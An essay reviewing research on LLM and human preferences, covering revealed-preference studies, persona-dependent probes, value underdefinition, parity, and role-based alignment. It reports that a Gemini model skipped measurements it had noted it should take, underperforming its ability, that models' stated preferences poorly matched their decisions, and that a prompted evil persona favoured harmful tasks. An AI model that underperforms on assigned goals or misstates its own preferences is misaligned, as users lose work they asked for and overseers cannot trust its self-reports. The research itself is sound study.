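In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred preferences from medical decisions instead. They asked four models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers they estimated how heavily each model weighted the possible mistakes. For example, if missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, someone who can't defer should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 20 per cent.

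The estimated costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions. The costs that the models themselves described in general terms matched only 24 to 58 per cent, so their statements about their preferences were a poor guide to what they did. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and assuming that they always defer would predict their decisions there just as well.

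Yamin and colleagues then added the true probability of disease to the prompt. This should have changed only what the models believed, but it also changed the utilities implied by their decisions. The models acted as though deferring had become less desirable. The attributed utilities were fairly accurate within one version of the prompt, but they no longer held after this change.

These experiments all look for preferences that nobody assigned to the model. Everitt and colleagues instead gave models a goal in their block-tower experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that the measurements were imprecise and that it should probably take several, and carried on without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

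The goal-directedness score uses a fixed goal and counts only performance above random building. Models ranked in much the same order on four different tasks, so the score is consistent across at least some changes. However, it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that stops measuring early may also be pursuing something it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

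Arghal and colleagues tested more directly whether a model keeps pursuing its goal when its surroundings change. They altered the model's maze in ways that left it equally difficult. The model pursued its assigned goal about as well as before, although it was easily drawn towards a useless key.

### Whose preferences they are

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across different writing tasks. They asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also without any writing task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

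In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For each trait, the researchers checked whether two contexts led to different choices, and found a significant difference in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. Changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the question. The effect of context was weakest in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so greater capability didn't make preferences more stable across contexts.

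In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, the broad order of categories mostly stayed the same, but the order within a category often changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to about four or about 25. The preference for Japanese lives would remain, but the exact rate would mean little. GPT-4o wasn't one of the five models tested.

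Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such measurements describe a model in a context rather than the model itself. They add that asking with no context doesn't reveal the model's true preferences, because that is one more context with its own pattern of answers. But some of the variation may be appropriate. Someone writing a video script for a client may choose what suits the video, and we wouldn't conclude from that that the writer has no preferences. Andrews's rule allows a model to choose differently in different roles, so to apply it we would have to decide in advance whether writing a script counts as a role.

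A model's internal activity can also provide evidence of preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked two models to choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a probe to estimate these utilities from each model's internal activity. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. A similar probe that used a separate program's representation of the text did worse, so the models' activity contained more than a description of the task.

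The researchers also changed the activity, strengthening the pattern that the probe had found while Gemma read one task and weakening it while Gemma read the other. This could move the chance of choosing a task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is the clearest evidence so far of an internal basis for a language model's preferences, though it covers only choices between tasks, and the researchers report the causal effect only in Gemma.

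The same experiment makes it harder to say whose preferences these are. When prompted to play an evil character, Gemma began to favour some harmful tasks. The probe, which Gilg and colleagues had trained only on the ordinary assistant, now rated harmful tasks above harmless ones. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's utilities. Those utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have predicted them badly. Altering the same pattern also changed the choices of the other characters they tried.

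The pattern therefore seems to represent how good an option is for whichever character the model is playing. The researchers could also use it to make the model choose tasks that went against its character, which is some evidence against the alternative that it represents obedience to the prompt. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

Gemma resembles a thermostat in that something inside it guides its choices, but anyone who writes the prompt can change the setting. For example, adding "you adore cheese" raised the probe's score for tasks about cheese and made the model more likely to choose them. It may still make sense to attribute preferences to the default assistant, since that is the character most users meet. But according to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, a model's character can also drift during a long conversation without anyone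 asking for a change, so the preferences we measure at the start may not guide it at the end.

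## What remains of human values if they are partly undefined

A person can still have values even if many reward functions fit everything they do. Suppose a man goes out for milk and comes home with sweets, and he says he doesn't want them but keeps buying them. On one account, he wants the sweets and is embarrassed to admit it. On another, he wants to stop and is weak-willed. The two accounts differ on whether a helpful machine should add sweets to his shopping list, but on both he prefers fresh milk to sour and would hate to lose a leg.

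We could therefore call a preference definite if every acceptable account of the person includes it, and undefined if the accounts differ. But then we need a way to decide which accounts are acceptable. By Armstrong's theorem, behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, including one under which the man wants to lose a leg but is very bad at bringing it about. None of his preferences is definite if we accept every such account, but a great many are if we assume that the absurd ones are wrong. So the theorem doesn't show that people have no values, but saying what those values are requires a normative assumption.

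### How far the comparison with baldness goes

Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are plainly bald. The reply from vagueness is that values also have both unclear cases and clear ones, such as nearly everyone's preference for being healthy over being ill.

This is a good answer to someone who denies that people have values, but it is less reassuring about a powerful machine that acts on those values. Few people have reason to seek out borderline cases of baldness, but a machine that looks for the highest-scoring outcome may find that outcome where our concepts are unclear.

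Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) describes two imaginary people, Mr Red and Ms Green, whose concepts of happiness differ slightly. Both say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree on 99.9 per cent of such questions without noticing the difference. Suppose Red gives pleasant feelings a weight of 60 per cent and a sense of meaning 40 per cent, and Green does the reverse. Both will rank a country that scores 8 for feelings and 7 for meaning above one that scores 3 and 2. But suppose a machine can redesign a society and has 100 points to divide between feelings and meaning. If it uses Red's concept, it will put all the points into feelings, for a score of 60. Green would give that society only 40, or zero if she thinks a life without meaning is worthless, compared with 50 for an even split.

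A powerful machine could also bring two clear judgements into conflict. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Most people would say no, but would also say that it is wrong to brainwash people into perfect obedience. These judgements are compatible as long as nobody can overwhelm most other people in ten minutes. If a machine could, a pleasant conversation with it might also be brainwashing.

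In *Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner suggests that a machine we could trust would notice such situations and stay away from them. He thinks people have no single set of true values, and that a machine need only aim for the "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". When different models of our preferences start to disagree in very strange situations, he thinks the whole idea of human preferences has broken down, and that there is no hidden paradise there for the right model to find. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if machines are inventing new technologies.

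People have sometimes successfully extended their values to new situations. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height. The aeroplane raised the question of whether they could forbid flights. Congress made the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change took little from landowners and made air travel possible. Sotala points out that a machine that knew people preferred the old rule, but not why, could not have made this judgement.

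Armstrong gave another example in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He thinks the statement that "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, although the people who wrote it didn't intend that. But a concept may have more than one reasonable extension. The everyday idea that it feels hot today led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how heat feels. Armstrong concludes that there is no true essence of human value for a machine to reach, so theory guarantees neither success nor failure. The reply from vagueness therefore works for familiar cases, but in new ones somebody may have to choose between extensions.

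### Defining values with normative assumptions

Armstrong thinks we have to define human values and cannot simply discover them. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody has searched for the teapot, but we feel the first question has a definite answer. Argentina officially won the match, but Diego Maradona scored one of their goals with his hand. We already know everything relevant about the match, so if we still disagree about who properly won, we disagree about what counts as winning.

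Many researchers describe their work as looking for a person's true reward function, as though it already existed and only had to be found. Armstrong thinks most of them are really proposing a procedure that defines the person's values. The difference matters when the procedure gives a strange result. Researchers who believe in a true reward function will try to make the procedure converge on it better, while Armstrong would have them ask whether the procedure is a good definition. Similarly, if players can hide fouls from the referee, we might ask whether the referee's decision should define who wins.

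*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a survey from 1950. When asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36 per cent of Americans agreed. When the interviewers first asked whether American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union, 73 per cent agreed that communist journalists should be able to do so from the United States. Armstrong thinks that many of these people cared somewhat about both press freedom and their country, and that the first question brought one or the other to mind. He considers it a mistake to ask which answer showed their real values.

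Defining someone's values requires normative assumptions, and Armstrong proposes taking them from how people already judge one another. *Three anchorings* compares three influences on what people will pay for chocolates. Almost everyone calls it a bias if people pay more after thinking of a high number, and a preference if they pay more because the chocolates taste better. If they pay less because the seller is rude, opinions will probably differ.

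To show how a machine might draw this distinction, *Anchoring vs taste* describes a simplified person who watches a film and then offers a price for a bar of chocolate. In one version of the film, someone spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The person offers £3 after seeing £100 or nuts, and £1 otherwise, so their behaviour follows the same pattern in both versions.

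The difference is inside the person. One part, the modeller, selects the relevant information and passes it to a second part, the assessor, which produces a price. The modeller passes on the nuts but not the wheel. The film also reaches the assessor, so the wheel still affects the price. Armstrong then adds a normative assumption that anything the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to what the person values. Under this assumption, the wheel is a source of bias and the nuts are probably a matter of taste. If an agent's modeller passed on the wheel but not the nuts, caring about nuts would be the bias. Armstrong accepts this result, but says he wouldn't call such an agent human.

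Programmers often make normative assumptions without noticing. Armstrong imagines a company that wants to remove clickbait from its website. Its programmers collect examples, train a network to recognise similar posts, correct its mistakes and repeat the process. They could use much the same method to recognise photographs of dogs, but a dog has a fairly objective definition. Clickbait is roughly something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so the programmers have to judge which clicks are mistakes in order to label it. They may be adding assumptions about what people want even when they think they are only fixing bugs. Armstrong thinks this is largely acceptable as long as the programmers realise they are doing it, because people make very similar assumptions about one another.

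The man's sweets resemble clickbait, since he buys them but says he doesn't want them. *Normative assumptions* suggests that regret is one of the main reasons we attribute values to ourselves, and that these values are usually the opposite of whatever we regret. So if the man regrets the purchase on the way home, we could count it as a mistake. If he also avoided the sweet aisle whenever he remembered how it affects him, that would be further evidence.

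Sotala suggests a different assumption, that the values that really matter to us are those that involve liking. Wanting and liking can occur separately, as they did in the rats with almost no dopamine. If the man craves sweets but hardly enjoys them, both assumptions count against buying them. If he enjoys every one and regrets it afterwards, the two assumptions conflict. As with the dieter's craving and resolution, we couldn't find out which should count by looking inside his brain.

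Even if Armstrong is right that there is no fact about what the man wants overall, it seems to me that there can still be a fact about whether a machine has served him well. Under every reasonable definition of his values, a machine that breaks his leg has served him badly. The objection that Armstrong's view rules out such facts does have force in unclear cases, where the answer depends on whoever chooses the definition.

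Armstrong admits that making human values rigorous "is not value-free". He says that whether our drunken behaviour reveals our true values depends on whether we want it to, and that we will probably decide this when sober. If the man with the sweets is at home when he chooses how to define his values, he may likewise favour the values he has there over the ones he has in the shop.

### Whether a rational self lies beneath our mistakes

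Many economists would say that the man should decide at home because he thinks more clearly there. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular, write that people often make choices they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, a planner should work out what people would have chosen under those conditions and help them choose it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*.

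In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They see no reason to think removing the errors would always leave a definite set of preferences.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having just been given a mug isn't a good reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

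Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. If his reasons favor one of them, he will choose it. But his reasons may not settle the choice, and he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. Even a perfect reasoner's choices might then depend on the display, so there may be no true preference for a planner to find.

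They accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, we can safely assume that customers want to pay less, because the prices rank the options regardless of how customers see them. We have no similar ranking for cake and fruit.

Hausman replied that we can often identify someone's real preference without supposing that there is a rational agent inside them. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets eating sugar, we have good evidence that he prefers fruit. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a defence of this kind, defining a person's purified preferences as the ones they would have if their attitudes fitted together, for example if they had no contradictory beliefs or circular preferences. These preferences needn't come from any special process in the person's head.

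This avoids the inner agent, but there may be several ways to make someone consistent. Joe could always choose fruit or always choose cake, and we can't use consistency alone to decide between these. We could treat his choices and regrets as evidence about what is good for him, but we would need some idea of what that is before we could decide which evidence to trust.

Another defence from economists is that people may have definite values but be unsure what they are. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, suggest that people who can't say what an option is worth to them can often compare it with something familiar and see which has more of each quality they care about. They show that reasonable learning from such comparisons could produce many of the patterns that economists have treated as irrational, including coherent arbitrariness. So we can't conclude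 that someone lacks a definite value just because their choices depend on context. But this explanation assumes that there is a value to be uncertain about, so it doesn't show that Joe has one.

Infante and colleagues, in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), answered Hausman by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too strict about resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. If we asked him which Joe is his true self, his answer might depend on where we asked.

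This seems right about Joe, but the man with the sweets may be different. If he says he doesn't want them even while paying for them, his judgement is the same at home and when he pays, and only his behaviour conflicts with it. We can then reasonably call the purchase a mistake without assuming he has a complete set of rational preferences. If he says it only at home, he is more like Joe. One experiment found that workers who chose a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. So we should ask the man at several times of day before deciding which kind of case this is.

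Infante and colleagues also describe a more modest way to use inconsistent preferences, which they call *regularisation*. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. The doctor can adjust the answers until they fit a usable model, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. Like Armstrong's approach, this defines preferences for a purpose instead of discovering them.

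### When neither option is better and they are not equal

SuperReasoner may be unable to rank cake and fruit because there is no ranking to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this relation *parity*.

The usual argument for such cases relies on a small improvement. Suppose a woman can't say whether a career in research would be better or worse for her than one in banking. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in research would make research better. Yet she may be just as undecided with the higher salary. So the careers weren't equal, although neither was better.

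We can reproduce this pattern by allowing several weightings of her values. Suppose research scores 8 for interest and 4 for pay, banking scores 4 and 8, and any weight on interest between 40 and 60 per cent is reasonable. At 40 per cent, research scores 5.6 and banking 6.4. At 60 per cent, the scores swap. Now suppose a pay rise lifts the pay score for research to 4.5. Research with the rise is better than research without it under every weighting, but it scores only 5.9 at 40 per cent, so it doesn't beat banking under every weighting.

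This matters for systems that learn from choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who provide preference data for training AI generally have to pick one of two options and can't say that the two are incomparable. The woman might pick research over banking one day and banking over the better-paid research job the next. Since she also prefers the better-paid research job to the original one, her answers form a cycle. An observer would conclude that she is irrational, although the questions should have let her say that the jobs were incomparable.

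Spizzirri argues that if basic values have no common measure, anyone who builds a single utility function for them must weight them arbitrarily, let the ranking change with the context, or leave some of them out. In the woman's case, a machine with the weight on interest fixed at 50 per cent would always produce an answer, but the machine's designer would have chosen that weight.

According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang thinks a machine that reaches a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide. She holds that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible, and that this distinguishes parity from cases where it is merely indeterminate which option is better. The paper disagrees and holds that arbitrary picking is permissible in some hard choices.

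One objection is that we may not need parity to explain the woman's hesitation. She could hesitate in the same way, even after the rise, if one career were better and she didn't know which, or if "better" were vague, as "bald" is. The explanation matters because more information would help her if she doesn't know which career is better, but not if the careers are on a par.

The man with the sweets raises a similar problem. If the pleasure of eating them and the benefit of going without are on a par for him, neither buying them nor leaving them is a mistake. Under Chang's proposal, a machine that did his shopping should ask him each time. But if he has already decided that he would be better off without them, the choice isn't hard in her sense, and asking again only gives him another chance to give in. The machine must therefore distinguish a hard choice from weakness of will before it asks,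 and the two may look the same from outside.

### Giving the machine a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that satisfying a person's preferences is the wrong goal for most AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between contexts. Even perfectly consistent preferences may be unacceptable, and we can't use expected utility theory to identify the unacceptable ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward function is still suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another, such as choosing a route by time and cost.

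For other purposes, they propose that an AI should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected agree on. They expect many systems with different roles, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into one goal for a single powerful machine.

This can make the man's case easier. A shop's ordering system should bring him the sweets he orders, and should not use his weakness to sell him more. A coaching program he has asked to help him cut down should question the same order. Neither system has to work out what he truly wants. We already expect people to act differently in different roles, and few of us would want a shopkeeper to behave like a doctor.

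It is harder for a general-purpose assistant, which may do both jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that such a system should follow the ideal of a good assistant. But to decide whether a good assistant would buy the sweets, we may have to ask what is good for the man or what he really wants, and the role was supposed to avoid that question. People also disagree about how protective an assistant should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should settle such disputes, and favour standards that people could agree on despite their different values. That is reasonable, but people may fail to agree, and those with more power may get the terms they want.

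An agreement can still be useful when the man's values remain unclear. Suppose he tells the assistant on Sunday never to buy sweets, and on Wednesday orders it to buy some. Sunday's rule is useless if the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, but he can never change his mind if it always obeys the first. He could instead agree in advance that any change to the rule takes effect after a day. People who disagree about whether he really wants the sweets could all accept this arrangement, although the length of the delay would still favour either the rule or the later order.
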